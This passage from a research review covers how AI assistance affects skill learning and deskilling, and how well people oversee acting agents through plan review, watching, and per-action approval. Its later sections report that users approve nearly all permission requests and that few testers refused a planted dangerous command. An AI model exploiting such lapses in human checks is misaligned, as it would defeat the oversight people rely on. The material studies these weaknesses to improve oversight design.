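None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what regular use does. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record AI use, so Yao looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after an error. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points. That difference is about 6% of the average gain, which is small even if AI caused all of it.

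AI use may not have caused the slower improvement. Someone who practises on easier problems would show the same pattern and also improve more slowly. The pattern became more common over the years when GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT appeared, but the timing of the increase doesn't closely match either release.

The association was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had also reached one of two elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants. Among recent entrants to one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, people whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern were on teams that scored somewhat higher. Yao's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that mostly the second group gets through the contests' qualifying rounds. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler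 one, that strong programmers solve more problems at the first attempt.

Yao also summarises two workplace studies with more encouraging results. In a three-month experiment, patent lawyers drafted better with AI. On a later task without it, the senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group, while the junior ones showed no average gain but produced more work that was very good and more that was very poor. In a call centre, workers still handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it. Their extra months on the job may explain some of the improvement, but they could clearly still do the work without the assistant.

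School data point the other way. In the records Fan describes, which cover 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive-learning platform, students spent less time on the kinds of problem AI could do after ChatGPT's release. Their scores rose in unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained. As with Codeforces, AI use was not randomly assigned.

### Loss of skill among experienced professionals

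Losing an existing skill is different from learning less from a new task. The best-known evidence of such a loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the video during the examination. Because the software was on only on some days, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

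The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed almost the same.

The study wasn't randomised, and other things changed at the clinics. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that examinations rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), concludes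 that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which wasn't significantly different from their original rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

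The Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore fade once people work without the software again. That seems plausible and would fit Osmani's idea of changed habits. But the Norwegian study also counted only larger growths, and its experienced doctors never found more growths with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. The results for these experienced doctors don't rule out a modest decline, though probably not one as large as in Poland.

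In both studies, the doctor handled the instrument throughout and the software only pointed things out. If the Polish result is real, a person can become worse at noticing things while still doing all the manual work. An on-screen guide that always marks the right button could have a similar effect, though missing a button is much less serious than missing an adenoma.

### From code and fractions to menus and tools

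Most of this evidence comes from studies of coding and mathematics that lasted from 15 minutes to a few weeks, so applying it to Excel or Blender takes some guesswork.

In most of the experiments, the AI only supplied an answer, which the person then typed, pasted or copied. In the Excel example, that is closer to direct instruction than to acting mode, since the AI chooses the action and the user carries it out. The results are therefore a reason for concern about guides that dictate every click, as well as agents that do the clicking. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because users no longer have to think about what to ask. They may be right, but an agent's user still has to describe the task, and pasting in an answer probably doesn't teach much anyway. None of these trials compared how much people learn when an agent does the work with how much they learn when the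 AI supplies answers.

Software also shows more of what its users need to know than a maths problem does. Someone who has forgotten where Conditional Formatting is can look through the Home tab, whereas looking at a fractions problem doesn't help someone remember how to multiply fractions. Software users need to remember that the feature exists and what it is for, and even an agent that does the work for them could teach them that by mentioning it. Concepts such as the difference between a coloured cell and a rule that colours cells are more like the ideas behind Trio, so the programming results are probably a better guide to how well people learn them.

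The biggest difference may be in what people can do without AI. In the experiments with large losses, people working alone could mostly do the tasks. Twenty-two of the 26 programmers without AI finished both Trio tasks, and the control groups solved about three-quarters of the final fraction problems. Many beginners get much less far alone with complicated software, as the first tests in *DigitalCoach* showed. Those who would give up without an assistant may not learn the program at all.

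## When step-by-step guidance teaches and when it does not

A guide may get those beginners through a task they would otherwise abandon. But a user can follow twenty correct directions and still be unable to repeat the task the next day. Suppose someone coloured the stock list by following click-by-click instructions, and a week later wants to highlight the late deliveries in a different workbook. They have to remember that Excel can colour cells by a rule, work out which cells the rule should test, choose a condition and find the menu. The agent did all of this the first time. The user only practised finding the button each instruction named, which is little help without the instructions.

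People sometimes learn from following directions, as many cooks do when they follow a recipe a few times and come to know it by heart. How much a user learns seems to depend on what they have to work out between steps, and on whether they ever have to manage without directions.

### Relying on feedback

The best-known account of how help can hinder learning comes from research on how people learn skilled movements. In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed experiments on telling learners how far off each attempt was. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988), a report for the US Army, summarises their findings. Almost all the experiments had measured people only while they were still getting feedback, and more feedback always looked better. A few had tested people again days later without feedback. In those, the people who had received feedback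 on only one attempt in ten, or in a single summary after 20 attempts, did worse during practice but better on the later test.

The guidance hypothesis explains this reversal. Feedback guides learners towards the right movement. But learners who get it every time come to rely on it and may never learn to detect their own errors, which does no harm until the feedback stops.

Schmidt and Shapiro also noticed a flaw in the early experiments on how often to give feedback. Everyone had received feedback ten times, so the people who got it on one attempt in ten had practised ten times as much as those who got it every time. In their own first experiment, 48 students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and aimed to take exactly 550 milliseconds. Two groups made 102 attempts each. One group learned its time after every attempt and the other after every third, and the second group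 made larger errors during practice. Two days later, without feedback, the second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Other experiments in the same project supported the hypothesis more clearly, especially those with summaries.

*Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994) compared people who practised moving to a target with either physical guidance or feedback on their results. Each kind of help was either frequent throughout practice or faded. The group with frequent physical guidance remembered the movement worst, and on a transfer test both groups with frequent help were less accurate than the groups with faded help. Telling software users what to click is more like physical guidance than feedback on results, so these findings suggest that marking the right button every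 time may teach poorly.

Later reviews make the hypothesis look much less secure, at least for feedback. In *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022) combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found that reducing feedback had no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterwards or on delayed tests, and judged the studies far too small to settle the question. A preregistered analysis of 37 studies, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, found that less feedback gave an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. This is the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.47). The two analyses cover the same literature, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

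Individual experiments still have conflicting results. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people who practised a balancing task improved when they got feedback on 67% of attempts, but not when they got it on 33% or 100%. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people who learned to coordinate the joints of one arm remembered the pattern better if they had heard feedback on every attempt rather than on half of them.

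There is no good basis for a rule such as "give feedback on every third step". There is better evidence that performing well with help is different from learning, and the trials of AI and skill found the same difference. Feedback in motor learning also comes after the learner has tried something, whereas an instruction to click comes before. A user who only follows such instructions makes no attempt of their own that could reveal a misunderstanding.

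### Following a route

Satellite navigation lets people follow correct directions without thinking about them. In *Computer-Assisted Navigation and the Acquisition of Route and Survey Knowledge*, Münzer, Zimmer and colleagues (2006) had people find their way around a zoo with either a navigation device or a map. The device users remembered the route well but had a poor idea of where places along it were in relation to one another. The map users had a better idea of the layout and remembered the route almost perfectly.

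The device users therefore did learn the turns from the directions, but they lacked the knowledge to take a different route. The equivalent in Excel would be someone who can repeat the clicks on the stock list but can't adapt them to a list of deliveries.

In *Wayfinding with a GPS-Based Mobile Navigation System*, Ishikawa, Fujiwara and colleagues (2008) compared people using a navigation device with people who had already walked the route once with a guide. The device users travelled further, stopped more often and drew less accurate maps. Being led can evidently teach people a good deal. The guided group may have learned more because they then had to find the way by themselves.

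There is much less evidence that guidance does lasting harm. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory*, retested 13 drivers after three years and found that spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more. With so few people and no random assignment, the result is only enough to justify a larger study. Forgetting is also less of a problem in software than on the road, because menu labels help users who have forgotten where a command is.

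### How much help to give

A tutor must repeatedly decide whether to give a student information or withhold it, because too much help leaves the student with nothing to work out and too little leaves them stuck. The researchers behind Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs that coach students through problems, call this the assistance dilemma and consider finding the right balance a fundamental open problem.

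Some results suggest that a moderate amount of help works best. In three experiments, students either solved a series of problems with a tutor's help or alternated between solving problems this way and studying worked examples, which show the full solution. Both groups learned about the same amount, but the group with examples learned more efficiently. Being shown an answer therefore needn't harm learning if the student soon has to solve a similar problem. In other research, on learning a skill at a computer, people who got delayed feedback later made fewer errors than those who got immediate feedback, and corrected more of their errors without help. One explanation is that immediate feedback competes for working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind at once.

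Working memory also helps explain why full directions suit beginners and hinder experts. Someone who has never used Excel has to keep the goal in mind while finding the Home tab, working out what "Highlight Cells Rules" means and remembering which cells to select. If they also have to devise the procedure, they may have no attention left to learn from what happens. Full directions remove some of that load. An expert already knows the procedure as a single unit, such as "put a rule on the quantities". With step-by-step directions, the expert has to break that unit back into steps, read things they already know and compare the agent's route with their own.

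In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples*, Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) observed this change in trade apprentices learning to program industrial equipment. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples, but as they gained experience they learned more by solving problems. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. The experienced Photoshop users who liked having steps skipped in Khurana and colleagues' follow-up may have felt something similar, though they described a preference, not a difference in learning.

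To judge how much help someone needs, a guide needs to know what they can do in the part of the program they are using. General computer experience isn't enough to go on. Even an accountant who knows Excel's formulas well may never have used conditional formatting. The most direct way to find out what a user can do is to let them try.

### What research on software manuals found

In *Paradox of the Active User*, Carroll and Rosson (1987) drew on years of watching people learn office software at IBM to describe two problems. People care about finishing the work in front of them, so they won't stop to learn a method that would save them time later. They also interpret a new program through what they already know, which helps them start but can mislead them. For instance, a typist who treats a word processor as a typewriter will expect the space bar only to move along the line.

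Both problems could easily occur with an AI guide. A user in a hurry will take the dictated clicks and skip the explanation. A user who thinks of colour as something they apply to a cell, like highlighter, may not see what a rule is for. Carroll and Rosson didn't think designers could remove either tendency, since both are reasonable ways for a busy person to behave. They recommended working with both tendencies, for example by building the teaching into work the user already wants to do.

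The standard training manual for IBM's word processor took learners through long drills, and many skipped ahead, lost their place and couldn't recover. In *The Minimal Manual*, Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues (1987) cut the text to a fraction of its length. They removed most of the introductions and reviews, organised the rest around real tasks such as typing a letter, and added help with recognising and undoing common errors. They also left out some steps on purpose so that learners had to work them out from the screen, and added open-ended exercises for learners to do alone.

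In an experiment with office workers who were new to word processing, those who used the minimal manual learned the basics in about 40% less time than those who used the commercial manual, and got more done on test tasks. The two manuals differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell which change was responsible, and a shorter text alone would save time. Still, the result shows that more complete directions do not always produce better learners. It is also relevant to current models, since most learners in the live coaching test found Gemini too wordy.

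In *Training Wheels in a User Interface*, Carroll and Carrithers (1984) changed the program instead of the manual. They disabled a word processor's advanced functions but left them on the menus. A beginner who picked one got a message that it wasn't available during training, and could carry on. Beginners learned to type and print a letter with either this training version or the full one. Those who used the training version finished sooner, spent less time on errors and did better on a test of how the system worked. They even spent less time on the kinds of error that the training version didn't block, presumably because they were less confused in general.

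*Stencils-Based Tutorials* (Kelleher and Pausch, 2005) presents a later, stricter technique called Stencils. It covered the screen of Alice, a program for making 3D animations, with a translucent sheet. The sheet had a hole over the control the learner needed next, with a note beside it, and blocked clicks everywhere else. People who used Stencils finished 26% faster than those who followed the same tutorial on paper, made fewer errors and needed less help from the researchers. The two groups learned about the same amount.

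Stencils is the closest of these to an AI guide that highlights the next button. The paper group apparently spent extra time searching for buttons without learning anything measurable from it, so a coach can probably point to controls without much harm. But the people who made fewer errors and finished sooner didn't learn more either. The study was also small, so it could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

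Training wheels and Stencils both stopped beginners from going wrong, but only the training wheels showed a benefit on a test of understanding. One possible reason is that the training wheels blocked a few risky actions and let the learner choose among the rest, while Stencils left only one possible click. The comparison is loose, because the experiments had different control groups and tests. If it holds, an agent that protects beginners should block the mistakes that are hard to fix and allow the rest. For example, it should let a learner colour the wrong cells, which Undo fixes, but not overwrite the quantities and save the file.

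### What a coaching agent should do

These findings suggest five habits for a coaching agent, some with better support than others.

A teaching agent should explain the purpose of a step in one sentence, when the user needs it. For example, "A rule will keep up with the stock" helps someone recognise the next job that calls for a rule. Most active users would not sit through a long explanation beforehand.

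A teaching agent should let the user attempt a step before showing how to do it, provided the user has some chance of success. A complete beginner can decide which cells hold quantities but can't guess that the feature is called Conditional Formatting, so withholding the name would only waste time. The agent should also help when the user is stuck, for example by giving a hint after three minutes without progress, as in the *DigitalCoach* retests.

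When the user makes an error, the agent should help them find it and, if they can't, explain the cause. Research on minimal manuals supports teaching people to recover from errors. The guidance hypothesis and the Trio trial both give a reason to let users practise noticing errors.

The agent should vary the task. Someone who colours the same column three times may simply memorise "C2 to C200, Greater Than, 40". With a different column and condition, they have to remember what each part is for. None of the software experiments above tested the effect of variation on its own, so this recommendation rests mainly on the difference between repeating a route and knowing the area.

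Finally, the agent should gradually reduce its help according to what the user does alone, because success with help is a poor guide, as Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment showed. An agent that withdraws help too early can quickly restore it if the user gets stuck, but a delay in withdrawing it may never be noticed because the user keeps succeeding.

The table shows these habits applied to three tasks over about a month. In the first two, the user makes a mistake while working with the coach, and the coach responds.

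| Attempt | Direct instruction | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Stock list: colour quantities above 40 in column C | "Drag from C2 to C200. Click Home, Conditional Formatting, Highlight Cells Rules, Greater Than. Type 40 and press OK." | "You want the colours to follow the stock, so you need a rule. Rules are under Conditional Formatting, on the Home tab. Which cells should this one test?" The user selects the whole column. "Look at what turned red. Is all of it quantities?" |
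| Price list, a week later: colour prices below 5 in column D, which ends with an average | "Drag from D2 to D150. Click Home, Conditional Formatting, Highlight Cells Rules, Less Than. Type 5 and press OK." | "This is a lot like the stock list. How would you start?" The user includes the average, which is 4.20. "One of the red cells isn't the price of a product. Can you find it?" |
| Delivery log, a month later: colour delays of more than 10 days in column F | "Drag from F2 to F90. Click Home, Conditional Formatting, Highlight Cells Rules, Greater Than. Type 10 and press OK." | "Try this one without me, and check the red cells before you save." If the user is stuck: "What did you use to colour the quantities?" |

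Every direction in the middle column is correct, and all three sheets come out right. But the user needs as many directions on the third task as on the first, and the agent has learned nothing about what they can do. The coach has seen the user make two similar mistakes about where a column of data ends, so it can watch for another on the third task. If the user completes that task alone, the coach also has some evidence of their operating skill, and if they check the red cells without a reminder, it has some evidence of their judging skill.

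Coaching takes more time on the first task and probably on the second. Whether it is worth the extra time depends on how often the user will need the feature again. For someone who colours cells once a year, the approach in the middle column may well be better.

### Two recent tests of AI coaching

There is still little evidence that AI agents can put such habits into practice. *AI Cosmos* (2026), by a team at Tsinghua University, describes a system in which AI agents with different roles work with a learner, and some lessons include a workspace for doing the task. In one of its two trials, students learned algorithms for programming competitions. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some used a chatbot told to act as a teacher and withhold complete solutions, and some used AI Cosmos, which also withheld solutions but let students write, run and fix their code in the workspace. All the students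 used the same underlying model.

In each of two sessions, students worked through one problem with the AI, tried a second with help only if they needed it, and solved a third independently. This was a simple kind of fading, and the sessions also had variation because the three problems used the same idea in different settings. A week later, everyone tried two new problems, and two experts graded the code without knowing which system each student had used.

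| | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot as teacher | AI Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Average score out of 100 | 61.5 | 49.8 | 68.0 |
| Problems mastered, out of two | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Mastered both problems | 17.6% | 11.1% | 36.8% |

The differences in average score weren't statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). Learners using AI Cosmos mastered significantly more problems than those using the teaching chatbot (*p* = 0.024), though this was one of many comparisons. Learners using the teaching chatbot scored lowest, below even those whose chatbot would give them the answer. That gap may be chance too, but it is a reason to worry that telling a model not to give solutions isn't enough to make it a coach.

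The trial's other weakness is that its analysis includes only the 54 students who finished everything, out of 140 recruited and 100 who took the first test. Some of the others already knew the material. But students had to solve each practice problem completely before moving on, so those whom a system taught badly may have dropped out, which would make that system look better than it was. The team describes the final test as contest-style but doesn't state that students had to take it without AI. It even suggests that, where learners can rely on generated code, their final submissions may partly reflect the system's help. If students could use AI, the scores don't measure unaided skill.

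*AI Cosmos* also reports a trial with 111 students preparing for a bar exam. Average scores rose by 22.8 points with AI Cosmos, 18.5 with the teaching chatbot and 15.7 with the ordinary one. The gain with AI Cosmos was significantly larger than with the ordinary chatbot, but not significantly larger than with the teaching chatbot. When the team retested 54 of the students four weeks later, the order was the same but the differences were not significant.

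If the workspace did help the programmers, it may be because they could act, see the result and correct it. Excel and Blender already let users do this by showing what each action did, so an agent that teaches these programs only has to leave the user something to decide.

The other test, in *Agentic Education* (Naboulsi, 2026), is of a course in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, teaches people to use Claude Code while they build a project such as a personal website. Over ten modules, the agent reduces its help in four stages. At first it explains every concept before learners use it and walks them through errors. Later it asks what they see in an error message before helping, then points them to the documentation and lets them debug first. In the last module it states the goal and leaves them to work on it. Beginners get four modules at the fullest level of help, and advanced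 users get one. The agent also has to stop and wait after every step, since otherwise it might deliver a whole module in one reply.

A small program adjusts this schedule by sorting the learner's messages by keyword. "Why does" counts as a good sign and "just do it" as a bad one. After three or more bad signs in a row, ignoring neutral messages, the system immediately gives more help. It is slower to withdraw help than to add it, because Naboulsi considers it worse to leave a struggling learner alone than to help a strong one too much. This is a simple way to adjust help, but it relies on how learners talk rather than what they can do. A very short reply to a long message counts as passive, so someone who sets up everything correctly and types "done" each time could end up with more help than they need.

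Twenty-seven software engineers from one organisation took the course and rated their own abilities before and after. Their average rating rose from 2.97 to 3.81 out of 5, and ratings rose for all ten skills. Beginners gained 1.18 points and advanced users 0.46, though the advanced users had started near the top of the scale. There was no control group, and the participants knew that Naboulsi had designed the course. Self-ratings measure confidence, which was a poor guide to learning among the students in Bastani and colleagues' trial. In answer to one question, the engineers said whether they could set up a hook, a script that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. Having them set one up with the teaching agent switched off would have been a better test.

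## Catching errors when the agent acts

A learner working with a coach can discover mistakes while making them. When the agent acts, it makes the mistakes, and the user can correct only the ones they notice. How many they notice depends on what the agent shows them and when, and on how much they know about the spreadsheet and Excel.

### What is left for the user to do

An acting agent can involve its user at four points. It can ask the user to approve a plan before it starts, or each action as it goes. It can let the user watch it work and interrupt. Or it can hand over the result for inspection. Many products combine several of these.

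The agent might get the stock list wrong by including the total in row 201, colouring the cells by hand instead of setting up a rule, or colouring C57, where Excel treats the quantity of 12 as text. Whether the user can see the mistake depends on when they look.

| What the user does | The total turns red | The agent colours by hand, with no rule | C57 turns red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a plan | Visible if the plan gives the range and the user remembers where the total is | Visible if the plan mentions the method and the user knows the difference | Not visible, because the plan is correct |
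| Approves each action | Visible in one prompt among several | Visible if the user knows what each command does | Not visible before the colour appears |
| Watches | Visible briefly, as the selection passes row 200 | Visible if the user knows the menus | Visible if row 57 is on the screen |
| Inspects the result | Visible at the foot of the column | Looks right until the stock changes | Visible to anyone who reads down the column |

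The warehouse manager could catch the red total and the red 12 in the finished sheet just by knowing the stock. Noticing the missing rule takes some knowledge of Excel at any stage. Omissions are even harder to catch. If the agent stopped at row 190, the manager would have to notice that some cells in the last ten rows should be red but aren't.

When the agent works through code, the approval prompts also contain commands that the manager probably can't read, and there are no clicks to watch. The manager can therefore judge only the plan and the result.

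### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that this leftover work is harder than it looks. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the jobs they couldn't work out how to automate. Typically, the operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

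Taking over requires skills that the automation has stopped the operator from using. Manual control gets clumsier without practice, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. The same could happen in offices. Someone who built stock lists for years will think to ask whether the agent used a rule, but a new colleague who has always had an agent may not know that rules exist.

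Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. It is even easier to click "Approve" on an agent's actions without thinking.

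A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator can't follow the computer's reasoning in real time, so can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

Only some of this applies to a spreadsheet. The manager doesn't have to correct a stock list within minutes, and knows at least as well as the agent which cells hold quantities. The fading of knowledge and attention seems more relevant, and better technology hasn't obviously fixed it. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

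Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until the fault is out of control. By that standard, an agent that colours one cell too many fails worse than the coding agent that emptied a participant's workbook in the AskEase study, because the user is less likely to notice the mistake.

### What happens when automation fails

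People who have been supervising a machine are often slow to take over from it, a problem researchers call being out of the loop. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and kept different amounts of control over it. How much control they kept strongly affected how well they understood the situation, and those who understood it less well took longer to make decisions when the expert system failed.

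Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive thinking. People who receive decisions process the information less deeply than people who make them. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone forgetting a skill, so it could apply on a user's first day with an agent.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a follow-up by Endsley and Kaber, found a different pattern. People with more automation tended to understand the situation better than people with less, and they recovered from failures about as well.

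Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment and calculated how closely the results followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. While everything worked, people and machines together did better with more automation (0.51). After a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse (−0.34). They also tended to understand the situation less well (−0.29).

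Onnasch and colleagues found the clearest trade-off where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, two of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described. A program on the safer side of that line would list the quantities above 40 and let the user decide how to mark them, while an agent on the other side would pick the rule and the range itself. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of the line, the correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and they recommend leaving people some part in both choosing and carrying out actions wherever it matters that they can take over.

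The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and both came from members of Onnasch's own team. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly whether data from such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex work.

A complete breakdown is also easier to notice than a wrong result. When a machine stops, everyone knows they have to take over, but an agent that colours the wrong cells reports that it has finished. Onnasch and colleagues counted failures to notice the machine's mistakes as signs of poor understanding of the situation, so their results on understanding are closer to this case, though more mixed. Of the 11 experiments that measured understanding, five showed that it got worse with more automation, four showed no effect and two showed that it improved.

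### Fewer errors and fewer catches

If people check less carefully as agents improve, a more reliable agent might not reduce the number of mistakes in the finished work. The figures in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Out of 100 tasks | Less reliable agent | More reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 20 | 5 |
| Share of wrong results the user catches | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong results caught | 16 | 1 |
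| Wrong results not caught | 4 | 4 |

In general, if the agent is wrong in a share *e* of tasks and the user catches a share *c* of the errors, a share *e*(1 − *c*) of tasks have an uncaught error. Here that share is 4% for both agents, so the warehouse acts on just as many wrong stock lists with either one. The more reliable agent still saves work, since the user repairs one result instead of 16.

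After finding one error in the better agent's 100 tasks, the user might also reasonably conclude that it is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. They would then have even less reason to check its work.

Attention may not fall this far, however. If the user caught half of the better agent's errors, only 2.5% of its tasks would end with an uncaught one. An agent that is wrong in fewer than 4% of tasks leaves fewer uncaught errors than either agent in the table, even if nobody checks its work. The top models in Artificial Analysis' office tests failed 2% of the time, so on routine work, the agent's reliability may already matter more than the user's vigilance. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, though, and the errors that remain may be the hardest to see, such as a misread number.

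### Reviewing a plan before the agent starts

Reading a five-line plan takes less time than watching fifty clicks, and the user can object before the agent has changed anything. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well this works with 248 people. In a simulation, an agent helped them with six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card and booking a flight, chosen so that the agent's plan was correct for three and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, and others could do both or neither.

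Most people trusted the flawed plans. People who couldn't edit them expressed distrust in only about one answer in eight. People who could edit plans made them slightly worse on average, mainly by changing correct ones. In an alarm-setting task where the original plan was correct, people who could edit it got the right result 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for those who couldn't.

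Editing clearly improved only one of the flawed plans. The task involved two currency exchanges, but the agent had put both in a single step, so it would carry out only one. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. To spot the problem, people needed to remember from a tutorial that each step should contain one action, and knowing about currency didn't help.

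In another task, planning a trip to Japan, the plan was correct but the agent often then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so reviewing the plan couldn't reveal the error. Reviewing each step raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%, but most people still approved the wrong trip or failed to correct it. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results, and each made the work more demanding in some respects.

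The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and current models would avoid many of its mistakes. People may be no better at spotting the remaining ones, though, since a stronger model's flawed plans presumably seem as plausible as its good ones.

Plan review may be more useful for correcting the agent's misunderstandings of the request. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. The prototype shows the user an editable plan and waits for them to accept it. Twelve people tried it, and when they changed a plan, they usually added a preference. The owner of the stock list could similarly read "colour the cells" and add that the colours should update, if they knew to ask for it. But the plan can't show them that C57 holds text.

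### Watching and stepping in

People seem to do better when they can see a mistake happening. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension in which the agent highlights its next action, explains the reason for it and waits up to five seconds, then goes ahead if the user doesn't object. The user can also pause the agent, do a few steps by hand and let it resume, and it will take those steps into account.

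Huq and colleagues tried this on 27 web tasks.

| Who did the work | Success with GPT-4o | Success with the much weaker Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 48% | 4% |
| Agent and person | 95% | 81% |
| Person alone | 89% | 89% |

With GPT-4o, the person stepped in less than once per task on average and did 15% of the steps. The result is impressive for so little work, but the users were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system and were presumably watching closely. The difference between the 95% and 89% success rates is also fewer than two tasks out of 27. With Llama, people did nearly half of the steps and still succeeded less often than when they worked alone.

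The users usually stepped in when the agent was repeating a useless action or had made an obvious wrong turn, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order. Both mistakes are easy to see from the clicks. A rule that covers one row too many would be much easier to miss in the five seconds *CowPilot* gives users to object, and a user who looks away during that time is counted as agreeing.

Ordinary users are likely to stop watching an agent while it works. Mozannar and colleagues gave their 12 participants three tasks to run at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Many said they would want to use such an agent to run tasks in the background. One participant, P12, was uneasy about letting it work alone but said that "watching what it's doing the whole time" would defeat the purpose.

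Participants varied widely in how carefully they checked the agent's work. P8 went through the code and every screenshot, while P10 glanced at the results as they appeared. Several others looked closely only if something in the output seemed wrong, which can catch a red heading but not a wrong number that seems plausible. People didn't always correct the errors they noticed. P1 saw that the agent had found five of the six recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". P9 realised that the aquarium prices hadn't come from the official website, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". These were test tasks with nothing at stake, so people might be stricter with their own money.

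Only the user could catch some of the errors. For example, the agent assumed that P5 didn't live in Washington state, which affected the price of the aquarium tickets. P5 needed no technical knowledge to correct this, but had to notice the assumption.

*Magentic-UI* also reports a large gain from simulated human help. Success on a set of research questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when another language model, with access to notes on how to solve each problem, played the human. The result suggests that a little information at the right time helps a lot, but it can't show whether a busy person would provide it.

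### Approving one action at a time

The largest published figures on approval come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate needn't mean carelessness, and people may reject a plan simply because they want something else. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with plans than with individual actions.

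Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired for a coding study without being told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

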